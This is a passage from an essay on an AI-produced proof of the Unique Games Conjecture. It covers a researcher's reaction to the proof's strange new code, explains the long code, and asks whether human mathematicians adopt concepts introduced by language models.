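The most promising candidate for a new concept is in the release's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is extremely hard to improve even slightly on the best known approximate answers. Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked on the conjecture for much of her career, gave her first impressions of the proof in messages that her husband published (Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*). She wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code" and called it "alien craziness". She also could not read the paper without help from AI.

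A code in this sense spreads a message over many bits so that someone can test it by reading only a few. In the long code, one of the best-known examples, the message is a choice among several options, and the encoding lists the answers to every yes-or-no question about that choice. With eight options there are 256 such questions, so a three-bit message becomes 256 bits long. Mihir Bellare, Oded Goldreich and Madhu Sudan introduced the long code in the 1990s. Johan Håstad soon used it to find the exact limits of approximation for several problems, and it became a standard tool.

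The new code is apparently neither the long code nor its later, shorter relative, and the proof has a Lean version. But Moshkovitz still suspects that there is a proof using a different code that she considers natural. If somebody finds that proof, mathematicians may keep the theorem and forget the strange code, much as Bloom preferred to think of Astra's number grids as lattices.

There appears to be no documented case yet of other researchers adopting a concept that a language model introduced. This is weak evidence about the October results, since hardly anyone had understood the proofs when they came out, and even the long code took time to spread. The lack of earlier cases is stronger evidence, but models have solved problems of this calibre only since 2026. Other models may also start using the new code before people do, which would make it part of a working body of mathematics that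 few people understand.
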